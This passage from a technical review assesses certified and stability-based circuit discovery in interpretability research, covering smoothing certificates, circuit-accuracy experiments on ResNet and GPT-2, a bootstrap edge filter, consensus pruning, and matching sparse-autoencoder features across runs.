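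The guarantee is deliberately pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible selector and edits. In Huang and colleagues' malware tests, smoothing gave some protection against attacks that changed far more bytes than the certified radius. A component can similarly survive many more than r edits, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

### What the proof establishes

Anani and colleagues make two claims that their proof does not establish. According to their theorem, a component that is "in" or "out" on the original dataset gets the same decision on every dataset within the radius. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged".

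The proof applies the *RS-Del* result to the majority vote, which shows that g′ stays above one half. But a component has to exceed τ again to be "in" on the edited dataset, and the proof does not show that it will.

The selector that reacts to one mislabelled prompt provides a counterexample. With d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the edge has g = 1 on the original dataset, so it is "in". After the mislabelled prompt is swapped in, the selector returns the edge on 60% of subsamples. This is still a majority, but it is below 0.95, so the decision becomes "abstain" and the edge drops out of the circuit. Conversely, if the original dataset contains the mislabelled prompt, the edge starts as "abstain", and replacing that prompt with an ordinary one brings the edge into the circuit. Both changes take one edit, which is within the certified radius.

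No one would use such a selector, and a single prompt usually has much less influence on one that averages its scores, such as EAP-IG. But the theorem is supposed to hold for any selector, so it is false as stated. The proof does show that up to r edits cannot switch a component between "in" and "out". They can still change either label to "abstain", or change "abstain" to either label.

The gap seems to go back to Fischer and colleagues, who state their theorem for a model that abstains but prove it by citing a result about majority votes. The circuits paper also has a smaller mismatch between its theorem, which covers datasets at an edit distance below r, and its proof, which correctly covers distances up to and including r. As written, the theorem with r = 1 would apply only to the unedited dataset.

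A guarantee for the circuit itself needs a margin on both sides of the threshold. Since r edits can move an inclusion probability by up to 1 − dʳ, a component is certain to stay in the circuit only if

g > τ + (1 − dʳ)

and a component outside the circuit is certain to stay outside only if

g ≤ τ − (1 − dʳ)

At d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, even a component with g = 1 fails the first condition. At d = 0.99, one edit moves g by at most 0.01, so the circuit cannot change if no component has an inclusion probability between 0.94 and 0.96. To guarantee this for five edits, there must be no components between 0.90 and 0.999. With six edits, no component can meet the first condition. The settings that protect the majority votes against 59 edits can protect the circuit against at most five.

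Researchers who want to keep the larger radius can make a more modest claim, which the proof supports. They can define the circuit by majority vote, as all the components with g above one half, and use the certificate to mark the members and non-members whose status r edits cannot change. They would still classify the uncertified components by majority vote, but note that the status of these components could change.

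### Subsamples with no data

A large radius requires a high deletion probability, which leaves the selector with very little data. In the most extreme setting for GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts and d = 0.99, 37% of the subsamples are empty, another 37% have just one prompt, and only 8% have three or more. Anani and colleagues also tried a radius of 59 with only 50 images, where about 60% of the subsamples would be empty.

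The radius formula is valid only if the selector returns a definite answer for an empty dataset and those answers count as votes. If that answer is that no component is in the circuit, every component misses at least 37% of the votes. Its inclusion probability is then at most 0.63, too low to pass the thresholds of 0.85 to 0.95 that Anani and colleagues use. But they report circuits with hundreds of edges at d = 0.99, so their implementation must treat empty subsamples differently. They don't describe how in the paper, but they have released their code, which is the first place to check before relying on the larger radii.

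Another possibility is that every edge gets a score of zero on an empty subsample and the selector breaks the tie arbitrarily, for example by returning the first q edges on its list. The formula is then valid, but the results are meaningless. Any edge outside that set misses the same 37% of the votes, so only edges in the set can be "in". Likewise, the radius of 229 for removed examples covers removing all 100 prompts in the dataset, which can be safe only for edges that the selector returns when it has no data.

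A component can be "in" based on its votes on real data only if the share of empty subsamples is below 1 − τ. With N prompts, this share is dᴺ, so d = 0.99 and τ = 0.95 require at least 299 prompts.

The obvious remedy is to discard empty subsamples and draw again, but this reduces the radius. Empty subsamples are the same for the original and the edited dataset, so they count towards the agreement between the two. Without them, the replaced prompts have more influence. Before redrawing, all r replaced prompts are missing with probability dʳ. This includes the cases where every prompt is missing, which have probability dᴺ. Excluding those cases changes the probability to

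(dʳ − dᴺ) / (1 − dᴺ)

The largest possible change in the inclusion probability is then (1 − dʳ)/(1 − dᴺ) instead of 1 − dʳ, and the majority is safe if

1 − dʳ ≤ (τ − 0.5)(1 − dᴺ)

The table shows the result of applying this condition to settings that Anani and colleagues report, each with 100 prompts. The last row is for the Greater-Than circuit that they tested on prompts with added distractions.

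| Task | τ | d | Reported radius | Radius with redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9 | 9 |
| IOI-Hard (longer prompts) | 0.85 | 0.99 | 42 | 24 |
| Greater-Than | 0.90 | 0.99 | 50 | 29 |
| Greater-Than, with distractions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 59 | 33 |

At these settings, replacements still have a larger effect than additions or removals, so the reduced radius holds for all three. If the released code redraws empty subsamples, the true radii at d = 0.99 are a little over half the reported ones. At d = 0.95, fewer than 1% of subsamples are empty, and the radius stays the same. A larger dataset also avoids the reduction. With 1,000 prompts and d = 0.99, subsamples contain ten prompts on average and only about one in 23,000 is empty, so the radius stays at 59 even with redrawing.

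Even with redrawing, 58% of the non-empty subsamples contain just one prompt when the dataset has 100 prompts and d = 0.99. To exceed τ = 0.95, an edge must therefore be selected on at least 92 of the 100 prompts when the selector sees each one alone. An edge selected that consistently keeps its majority even if someone replaces a third of the prompts, which explains how a certificate can cover such a large edit.

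Few edges are likely to be that consistent, because EAP scores vary so much between inputs. An edge can rank high when the selector averages over all 100 prompts but miss the cutoff on many single prompts. It would then be labeled "abstain", even though the circuit from the full dataset includes it. The certificate always applies to the vote over subsamples, and with subsamples of one or two prompts, its result may have little in common with the full-dataset circuit.

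Huang and colleagues reduce the equivalent problem for malware by training their classifier on files with randomly deleted bytes, because smoothing generally works poorly with conventionally trained classifiers. Algorithms like EAP-IG have no training step that could adapt them to tiny datasets, so the only solution is to keep enough examples in each subsample, either by accepting a smaller radius or by collecting more data.

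### Certified radius and expected false selections

Both guarantees start from the same votes, but they answer different questions.

| | Bound on false selections | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The whole dataset, drawn again from the same distribution | Up to r examples, in any way |
| Assumptions | Independent examples, and for the 2010 version also exchangeability and a selector no worse than guessing | None about where the data come from or how good the selector is |
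| Conclusion | A limit on the average number of irrelevant or unlikely components kept | Each certified component keeps its majority vote |
| Source of chance | The data and the subsampling | Only the subsampling |
| Subsamples | Random halves, usually in complementary pairs | Independent deletion with d above 0.5 |
| Larger selection size q | Weakens the bound | Does not affect the radius |

The certificate does not measure whether a component is relevant, so it needs no assumptions about relevance. A selector that ignores the data and always returns the first 50 components on its list would have all 50 certified at every radius, because no edit could change its output. The 99.9% confidence that Anani and colleagues report is the probability that 1,000 random subsamples have not led to an unjustified decision, not the probability that a component belongs in the circuit.

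Even when the bound on false selections is low, a single example could still decide whether a particular component is kept. Each example is in half of the subsamples, so if the selector is sensitive enough, replacing one example could change a component's selection frequency by 0.5.

The certificate is more useful than the bound when the main worry is the dataset itself, for instance because some prompts may be mislabeled or because someone may have chosen them to produce a particular circuit. It also works where the bound is little help, as with dense circuits or prompts written from shared templates. Only the bound is relevant to how many components were selected by chance.

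Using both the standard bounds and certificates against edits takes two sets of runs, because the standard bounds require half-samples, which cannot certify any edits. For selectors that allow caching, the second set takes very little extra computation.

A circuit could satisfy both guarantees and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses this problem with methods from neural network verification, which can prove that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous range of inputs. Anani and colleagues point out that this approach is limited to small models and datasets because it relies on exact verification.

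## What the method has done for circuit discovery

A certificate limits how much the votes can change, but it doesn't show that voting produces better circuits. To test that, Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary ones in three image classifiers and in GPT-2 small. The certified circuits were generally smaller and often scored higher, but for the image classifiers the score is a poor measure of whether a circuit explains the model.

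### Certified circuits in image classifiers

Most of the experiments use ResNet-101, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. For each of 100 categories, Anani and colleagues took 50 images as the concept dataset and searched the 3,840 neurons at the ends of the network's four main stages for those that recognise the category. The selector scores each neuron on the images and keeps the highest-scoring share in each stage. They tried three scores: relevance (how much the neuron contributed to the prediction), activation (how strongly it responded) and rank (its position when the neurons are sorted by activation within each image).

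To test a circuit, they set every candidate neuron outside it to zero and ran the network on images of the circuit's own category. Circuit accuracy is the share of these images that the network still classifies correctly, averaged over the categories. They tried many circuit sizes and reported the best accuracy for each method.

They also ran the ImageNet circuits on four other datasets. ImageNet-A consists of photographs collected because standard classifiers get them wrong. OOD-CV shows familiar objects in unusual settings, poses or weather. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with various artificial corruptions, of which they used only one kind of blur. ImageNet-O shows objects that belong to none of the 1,000 categories. These are the results for relevance, the score that worked best:

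| Test images | Whole model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Neurons kept, ordinary | Neurons kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 70% | 42% |

The differences in accuracy are too large and consistent to be noise. Category-by-category tests comparing the two kinds of circuit gave p-values below 0.001, except on OOD-CV, which covers only six of the categories.

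The other two scores gave much smaller gains. With the activation score, accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.82 on ImageNet and from 0.20 to 0.36 on ImageNet-A. With the rank score, it rose by one to four points on every dataset. A preprint from February 2026 had reported an increase from 0.47 to 0.83 for rank on ImageNet. In the later version, the ordinary rank circuits score 0.81 and the certified ones 0.82, so nearly all of the earlier gain came from a weak baseline.

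The ImageNet scores come from the same 50 images that the selector used to find each circuit. Both methods have this advantage, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the circuits would probably score below 0.95 on new images. The best circuit size also differs between test sets, and finding it requires looking at the test scores, so a researcher who had to fix the size in advance would do somewhat worse with either method.

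### What circuit accuracy measures

The whole model classifies 7% of the ImageNet-A images correctly, while the certified circuits get 94% right. A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes, but these circuits disagree with the model on at least 87% of the images, the gap between the two accuracies.

The circuits can score higher than the model because each one is tested only on images of its own category. A subnetwork that output "goldfish" for every image would score 1.0 as a goldfish circuit. The correct label determines which circuit is run on each image, while the model has to choose between 1,000 categories without that information. The 94% is therefore not evidence that the circuits recognise difficult images better than the model does.

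The preprint also reports that on ImageNet, the certified relevance circuits correctly classified 96% of images from their own categories and 1% of images from other categories. The whole model classified 83% of the images from other categories correctly. On ImageNet-A, the circuits scored 94% and 0%. Anani and colleagues take the low accuracy on other categories as a sign that a circuit contains only what is specific to its category. But a network that always answered with that category would score 100% and 0%, which is almost the same result.

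Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show which wrong answers the circuit gave. The missing number is how often the goldfish circuit answers "goldfish" when shown something else. If it rarely does, the circuit is a real goldfish detector, but if it nearly always does, removing the other neurons has only made "goldfish" its default answer.

The ImageNet-O results make the second explanation more plausible. None of those images shows an object from the 1,000 categories, so every answer the network can give is wrong. A score of 0.98 can only mean that a circuit assigns 98% of the images paired with it to its own category. The images are clearly misleading, since the whole model makes the same mistake on 81% of them, but the circuits make it even more often.

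As the circuit grows, its accuracy rises to a peak and then falls towards that of the whole model. Faithfulness could not follow this pattern, because the whole model would score best on any measure of similarity to itself. Anani and colleagues suggest that large circuits bring back features that support competing categories. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the smaller circuits score well because they lack evidence the model normally uses.

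Ordinary circuits have the same problem. In the preprint, ordinary relevance circuits with 40% of the neurons scored 62% on their own ImageNet-A images and 0% on the others. The experiments show that removing neurons with divided votes leaves a smaller subnetwork that favours its category more reliably, but not that this subnetwork is closer to how the model recognises the category. Setting most of the neurons to zero could also push the network far outside its normal range, a danger Hanna and colleagues warned about.

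The gains nearly disappeared in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points on all five datasets. The 9,216 candidate neurons in this model are the outputs of the MLPs in its 12 blocks. One possible reason for the smaller gains is that zeroing these neurons changes the model less. A transformer adds each MLP's output to a running total that also contains the contributions of the attention heads and earlier blocks, so zeroing part of that output leaves the rest of the total in place. In a ResNet, zeroing a neuron at the end of a stage removes everything that neuron would have passed on. If so, the large ResNet gains depend partly on how severe the ablation is.

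### What the high threshold adds

Certified circuits use votes from many subsamples and require near-unanimity. To separate the effects of these two changes, Anani and colleagues also built circuits by simple majority, keeping every neuron that the selector returned on more than half of the same 1,000 subsamples. The majority circuits scored higher than the ordinary ones, and the certified circuits scored much higher than the majority circuits on all five image datasets.

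A simplified calculation shows why the threshold matters so much. Suppose the selector keeps neurons whose average score is above a fixed cutoff c, and that a neuron's scores on the N images have mean m and standard deviation s. If the selector deletes each image with probability d, the neuron's average over a subsample varies around m with a standard deviation of about

s√(d / ((1 − d)N))

With d = 0.6 and N = 50, this is 0.17s. The neuron wins a majority if m > c, which is the same condition as for a single run on all 50 images. Certification needs 982 votes out of 1,000, so the neuron's average has to be about 2.1 of these standard deviations above the cutoff:

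m > c + 0.36s

The high threshold therefore penalises neurons whose scores vary a lot between images. With a cutoff of 1, a neuron with a mean score of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 2 is chosen in most subsamples but not certified, because certification would require a mean of 1.73. A neuron with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is certified despite its lower mean, because it needs only 1.18.

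For selectors that average their scores, ranking neurons by m − 0.36s after a single run should give similar circuits without subsampling. This baseline would show how much of the improvement comes from penalising neurons whose scores vary. The calculation is approximate because the real selector keeps a fixed share of neurons, so its cutoff moves between subsamples. It also doesn't explain why the majority circuits beat the ordinary ones, although skewed scores might.

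Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 40 times with different random seeds, and the certified circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. All 40 repetitions used the same 50 images, so this agreement shows only that 1,000 subsamples are enough for precise votes. It is not comparable to the instability that Méloux and colleagues found, which came from changes in the data, though Anani and colleagues contrast the two.

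The preprint describes a better test, which repeats the search for each circuit on the shifted datasets and compares the result with the ImageNet version. The certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap than the ordinary ones, except on ImageNet-O, where overlap varied widely for both methods. This is evidence that certified circuits are more stable when the data really change, though the comparison used the circuit size at which certification improved accuracy most.

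Stronger certificates require more images. The circuit size was fixed at 60% of the neurons. With 50 images per category, accuracy fell sharply once the nominal radius exceeded about three, and the procedure abstained on 50–75% of neurons at the larger radii. With 500 images, accuracy stayed level up to a radius of 11, and the procedure abstained on less than 30% of neurons.

### Certified circuits in GPT-2 small

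The language experiments use a more informative score. Anani and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three tasks: IOI, a harder version with longer prompts, and Greater-Than. For each task, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit, another 100 to test it, and 100 more with distractions, such as a discussion of a necklace before the sentence the model has to complete. A circuit gets a prompt right if its most likely next token is the correct name or year. The correct answer changes from prompt to prompt, so a circuit can't score well by always giving the same one.

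On the ordinary test prompts, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the EAP-IG circuits with 38–75% fewer edges. On IOI and Greater-Than, accuracy reached 100% even with distractions, so the circuits could improve only in size. On the harder IOI task with distractions, the certified circuit used about 30% of the model's edges and scored 91%, compared with 85% for EAP-IG.

The way the settings were chosen biases these figures in favor of the certified circuits. Anani and colleagues tried all nine combinations of three thresholds and three deletion probabilities. For each task and type of prompt, they reported the combination with the highest accuracy on the test prompts, breaking ties by choosing the smallest circuit. EAP-IG had no comparable settings to tune. With 100 prompts, accuracies of 91% and 85% have standard errors of about three and four points, so picking the best of nine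 could account for much of the six-point gap. When several combinations reach 100% accuracy, the reported size is the smallest among them.

Their results also suggest that the choice of settings had little effect. They plotted accuracy against circuit size for three fixed combinations of settings, and all three curves were almost identical and matched or exceeded EAP-IG at every size. But all three combinations used a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves 37% of subsamples from 100 prompts empty. The curves are evidence that the circuits perform well, however the code handles empty subsamples, but they don't support the radii of 42 to 59 reported for those circuits.

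The reduction in edges is therefore the most credible benefit in these experiments. Choosing the settings on separate prompts would have made it more convincing. It would also help to compare the circuit's margin for the right name with the model's, because a circuit can rank that name first every time but by a much larger or smaller margin than the model does.

### Filtering edges by their bootstrap scores

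The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) scores these two qualities separately. Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one by the same margin as the whole model does. The benchmark tests nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A margin twice the model's improves CPR but worsens CMD.

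Nikankin and colleagues entered the benchmark's 2025 shared task with their filter, which removes edges whose scores change sign between samples of prompts. An edge's score is positive if the edge helps the model give the right answer and negative if it hurts. Across ten samples, the sign changed for 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores in GPT-2 small on IOI, and for 6.5% in a Qwen-2.5 model on multiple-choice questions.

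Their filter draws ten bootstrap samples and recomputes every edge's score on each. If the ten scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the filter keeps the edge when the interval

μ ± 1.96σ/√10

lies entirely on one side of a fixed threshold. The benchmark's usual algorithm then builds the circuit from the remaining edges. This differs from stability selection because it resamples the scores and builds the circuit only once, so no edge collects votes.

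The filter is also much weaker than its 95% confidence level suggests. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a full-sized dataset, so σ estimates how much an edge's score would vary between datasets. The filter divides σ by √10, which gives the precision of the mean of ten runs instead. The resulting interval is μ ± 0.62σ, and if the threshold is zero, an edge with no true effect passes about 55% of the time instead of 5%. More runs make this worse because they shrink the interval without adding new data. With 1,000 runs, such an edge would pass about 95% of the time.

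The next table shows the effect of the filter alone, measured on the benchmark's validation data. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt. ARC is a set of school science questions, and the results here are for the easy ones.

| Model and task | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
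| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter raised CPR in all six cases, by between 1% and 16%. It worsened CMD, the circuit's distance from the model, in four cases, and for Qwen-2.5 on IOI that distance grew elevenfold. The two metrics are measured on different circuits, because the benchmark ranks edges by signed scores for CPR and by absolute scores for CMD. Part of the worsening in CMD seems to come from the balance between helpful and harmful edges. When Nikankin and colleagues also required a minimum share of edges with positive scores, the distance for Qwen-2.5 on IOI fell from 0.285 to 0.157, which was still six times the distance without the filter.

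Some of the CPR gains are too small to be reliable. On MCQA, where the validation set has only 50 questions, Qwen-2.5 scored 1.39 with five bootstrap runs, 1.25 with ten and 1.08 with fifteen, compared with 1.24 without the filter. The team chose ten runs based on these same validation scores. On the public test data, they combined the filter with an exact optimisation method that picks the set of connected edges with the highest total score. This raised CPR in four of the six cases and lowered it slightly in the other two. Their chosen method for CMD does not use the filter.

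*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* suggests that removing inconsistent edges may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. In most of the validation results for the filter alone, though, the filtered circuit behaved less like the model. The private test results don't isolate the filter's effect, because they cover only the filter combined with the team's two other changes. That combination produced circuits that were closer to the model than those from standard EAP-IG in three of nine cases, equally close in three and further away in three. The worst case was a Llama model on MCQA, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for standard EAP-IG. On this evidence, the filter helps to find circuits that do well at the task, but not circuits that match the model.

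### Voting over pruning settings

*CIRCUS*, a method by Parekh, varies the researcher's pruning settings instead of the data. Each setting prunes the same attribution graph, a map of how strongly the parts of a model influence one another on a prompt. An edge's inclusion score is the share of settings under which it survives, and the consensus circuit consists of the edges with a score of 1. Edges with intermediate scores depend on the settings, and Parekh treats those with the lowest scores as noise. In *The Parliament in the Model*, a blog post presenting the method, Parekh instead describes runs that also vary the examples and the attribution method, and an edge only has to survive in more than half of them. The experiments use the stricter rule, with a single graph and different pruning thresholds.

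Requiring unanimity doesn't help when the settings are nested, meaning that each stricter setting keeps a subset of what the looser ones keep. If three settings keep the top 100, 200 and 400 edges, the edges that survive all three are the top 100. The consensus circuit is then identical to the strictest single circuit, and an edge's inclusion score depends only on its rank. The vote adds information only if two settings each keep some edges that the other drops.

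The preprint's main quantitative result is that consensus circuits in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits, with comparable explanatory power. This ratio is easy to inflate, because a single very loose setting can make the union arbitrarily large. In the nested example, the union is four times the size of the consensus. Adding a setting that keeps 4,000 edges would make the union 40 times the size of the consensus without changing the consensus.

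In a more demanding comparison, the consensus circuit lost to the best single setting on 44 of 50 prompts. A researcher can identify the best setting only after seeing the results, and might not do as well when choosing one in advance. The consensus could still be a sensible default when there is no good way to choose, but the result gives no reason to prefer voting if researchers can tune the settings on separate prompts.

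The patching experiment described in the first section is the best evidence that the consensus circuits affect the model's output. Patching their nodes shifted the output by 19.4 on average, 57% of the ceiling of 34.2. Patching the same number of random nodes shifted it by 6.8, but patching nodes with matched influence scores shifted it by only 1.6. This is odd, because the matched nodes have higher influence scores than the random ones and should have had a larger effect. The consensus nodes had about twelve times the effect of the matched nodes and three times that of the random nodes, and the second comparison is safer until someone explains the discrepancy.

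Parekh acknowledges that the error guarantees of stability selection do not carry over. Two prunings of the same graph are not independent, unlike selections on separate halves of the data. A misleading edge with a high score is likely to survive pruning at every setting.

In a later workshop version, Parekh reports that the consensus circuit is 28 times smaller than the union and retains 86% of the full graph's influence. He calls the retained share a certificate because a smaller share provably means a less faithful circuit. Unlike a certified radius, this certificate gives no protection against changes to the data.

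The new version uses the retained share to flag model outputs that a person should check. Its precision is 0.78 and its recall is 0.90, so 78% of the flagged outputs needed checking, and it flagged 90% of all the outputs that needed it. How good this is depends on the share of all outputs that needed checking. The result would be impressive if that share were only 10%, but if it were 78%, flagging a random 90% of outputs would give the same precision and recall on average.

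## Features that must be matched from run to run

A regression variable or an edge in a graph is the same component in every run, so a researcher can simply count how often it is selected. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no fixed identity across training runs. A feature's number is only its position in a list, and shuffling the list leaves the SAE's output unchanged, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Feature 12 in one run therefore has no particular connection with feature 12 in the next. If a researcher retrains the SAE, the selection frequencies depend on how the researcher matches features between runs.

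### Selecting from a fixed dictionary

Features do not need to be matched from run to run if the researcher trains the SAE once and repeats only the choice of relevant features. Suppose the aim is to find features that separate five-star reviews from one-star reviews. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average each feature's activation over the tokens of a text and pick the feature whose mean differs most between the two sets of texts. A selector for stability selection can use the same method but keep the q features with the largest differences.

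Say there are 100 reviews of each kind, q = 20, and an SAE with 16,384 features that was trained on other text. The researcher stores each feature's average activation on each review, then repeatedly draws half of the reviews of each kind and picks 20 features. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a feature always needs a difference of 0.25 to make the top 20. Two of the features selected on the full dataset behave very differently:

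- A feature for words of praise has a difference of 0.40, and its activation varies between reviews of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its difference in a half-sample has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the selector picks it in more than 99% of runs.
- A feature for a brand name has an activation of 10 on three of the five-star reviews and zero on all the others, so its difference is 0.30. Each of the three reviews adds 0.2 to the difference in a half-sample. The selector picks the feature only when at least two of them are in the sample, which happens in half of the runs.

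A threshold of 0.9 keeps the praise feature and drops the brand name, although a single run would have listed both. The 2010 bound on false selections is 20²/(0.8 × 16,384) = 0.03. But features that never fire on these reviews can't be selected, so they shouldn't count towards the 16,384. If only 5,000 features fire, the bound rises to 0.1.

These results apply only to this dictionary. They do not show whether a second SAE would contain a praise feature at all.

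### Deciding that two features are the same

To check whether a feature recurs, the researcher has to retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and compare features across runs. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The usual method takes one run as the anchor and, for each of its features, finds the closest direction in every other run. The feature counts as present in a run if the cosine similarity reaches a cutoff, typically 0.7.

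Suppose an anchor feature's closest matches in ten other runs have cosines of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82, 0.77, 0.73 and 0.45.

| Similarity cutoff | Largest angle allowed | Selection frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.4 |

With τ = 0.6, the feature passes at the first two cutoffs and fails at the third. Many real features are in this range. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained from different random seeds on four language models and found that the average cosine of the closest match was between 0.75 and 0.80.

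A cosine of 0.7 is far too high to be a coincidence. In the 512 dimensions of the smallest of these models, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.044. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, none of its features matched at 0.7. But two features that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other, because the lowest possible cosine between them is 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02. With a cutoff of 0.9, the lowest possible cosine is 0.62.

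The direction also doesn't determine when a feature fires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. Such mismatches seem to be uncommon among features that recur. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of stable features and those of their closest matches, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-closest.

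Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied a stricter test to two image models. Li removed a feature's contribution, separately removed its match's, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

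Li also compares what two features add at the layer where the SAE operates. If c is the cosine of their directions, ρ the cosine of their activations and r the ratio of their sizes, the relative error from swapping one for the other is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

The best possible ratio, r = cρ, gives an error of 1 − (cρ)². To meet Li's limit of 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87, so a pair with c = 0.7 fails even if both features fire on exactly the same inputs. This check at the layer disagreed with the output test on at most 1.3% of the matched pairs in any setting, so it is a good guide to whether features are interchangeable. A cutoff of 0.7 is reasonable for checking whether something similar recurs, but a researcher who wants to treat matched features as interchangeable needs a cutoff of about 0.9 and a check on their activations.

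### One-to-one matching and split features

Taking the closest match allows two anchor features to share a partner. One-to-one assignment prevents this by pairing every feature with exactly one feature in the other run. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two features in run A have these cosines with two features in run B:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
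| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

B1 is the closest match for both A1 and A2. The Hungarian algorithm, which matches features one to one, pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 because their total similarity of 1.65 is higher than the 1.25 from the other pairing. With a cutoff of 0.9, closest matching finds the near-identical pair A1 and B1, but the Hungarian algorithm finds no match.

Such conflicts are rare in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the sets of features matched by the two methods. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. One-to-one assignment still needs a cutoff, because it pairs every feature, even those with no real counterpart.

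The choice matters more when one feature splits into two. Suppose six of ten dictionaries have one feature for dogs, and the other four have one for pet dogs and one for working dogs. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if each part fires as the whole would on its share of the inputs, the similarity between the part's activations and the whole's is the square root of the part's share of the total squared activation. For two equal parts, this is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. For an 80/20 split, the similarities are 0.89 and 0.45. With an even split, the cosine between the whole's direction and each part's can also be 0.71, if the parts' directions are perpendicular and the whole's is midway between them.

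The table gives the selection frequencies for an even split, counting each feature's own run. These frequencies hold if the four split dictionaries divide the feature in the same way and one-to-one assignment pairs the whole feature with each part equally often.

| Feature | Closest match, cutoff 0.7 | One-to-one, cutoff 0.7 | Either method, cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
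| Each part | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With a similarity cutoff of 0.9 and τ = 0.7, the researcher would keep neither the whole feature nor its parts, even though all ten dictionaries represent dogs.

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid all-or-nothing matches by using optimal transport. They give each feature a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then look for the way to move one dictionary's weights onto the other with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty is lower for moving weight between similar features. In the dog example, half of the whole feature's weight goes to each part, and a researcher could add the two halves to make a full vote. In a complete dictionary, the weight is also shared with other features, so the fractions are less tidy.

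### Pooling the features from all runs

A feature that is missing from the anchor run can't get any votes. Pooling the features from every run and grouping similar ones removes this dependence on the anchor. *Icasso* has done this since 2003 for independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones, into their sources. The documentation of stabilized-ica, a current implementation, describes the procedure:

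1. Run ICA many times with different starting points and, optionally, a different bootstrap sample each time.
2. Pool the components from all the runs.
3. Group them by the absolute correlation between them, repeatedly merging the two groups whose members are most similar on average, until there are as many groups as components in one run.

Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* explains that a compact group forms when runs keep producing a similar estimate despite the randomisation. With 100 runs of 20 components each, a perfectly stable component would form a tight group of 100 estimates, one from each run. Unstable components also end up in some group, so the researcher must check how similar the members are. To calculate a selection frequency, one should count the runs represented in a group rather than its members, because a run that splits a component may contribute two.

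Grouping features is difficult at the scale of SAEs. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained have about 1.6 million features in total, or more than a trillion pairs. They pooled features with a simpler method, going through them one at a time and adding each one to the pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there was below 0.7. The result can depend on the order, since an early feature can keep out several later ones that are not similar to each other.

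They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 pooled features that recurred most often and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much of the variance in the model's activations as an ordinary SAE. Of these methods, this is the closest to stability selection for SAEs, although it keeps a fixed number of features instead of keeping every feature above a frequency threshold. The extra training made some features less likely to recur, so a researcher should recalculate the frequencies afterwards.

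Consensus clustering, the method of Monti and colleagues, avoids matching groups across runs. It groups samples, such as patients, and because the patients stay the same while the groups change, it can track pairs of patients instead. According to *M3C*, a software package based on the method, it records the fraction of runs in which each pair falls into the same group, and a perfectly stable result contains only zeros and ones. Counting how often two tokens activate the same SAE feature would similarly show which tokens belong together, but not which feature to keep.

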